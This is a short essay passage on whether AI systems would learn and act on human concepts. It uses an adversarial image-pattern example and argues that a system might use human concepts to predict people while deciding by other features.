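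One reply is that human concepts still help to predict a world full of people. If somebody adds the cat pattern to a picture of a dog, people will still call it a dog, and a child will still ask to pet it. A system that predicts only the label might do well with the pattern, but one that also predicts what the child will do needs to know what the child sees. People also build roads for cars and chairs for sitting, so human concepts help to predict the physical world as well as human behaviour. This reply applies much more strongly to a general system that works among people than to a network that only labels photographs.

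The reply gives such a system a reason to have human concepts, but less reason to base its own decisions on them. It could use "dog" to predict what people will say and the faint pattern to decide what to do. It would also have less reason to have human concepts where people have little influence on events, such as in a factory run entirely by machines.
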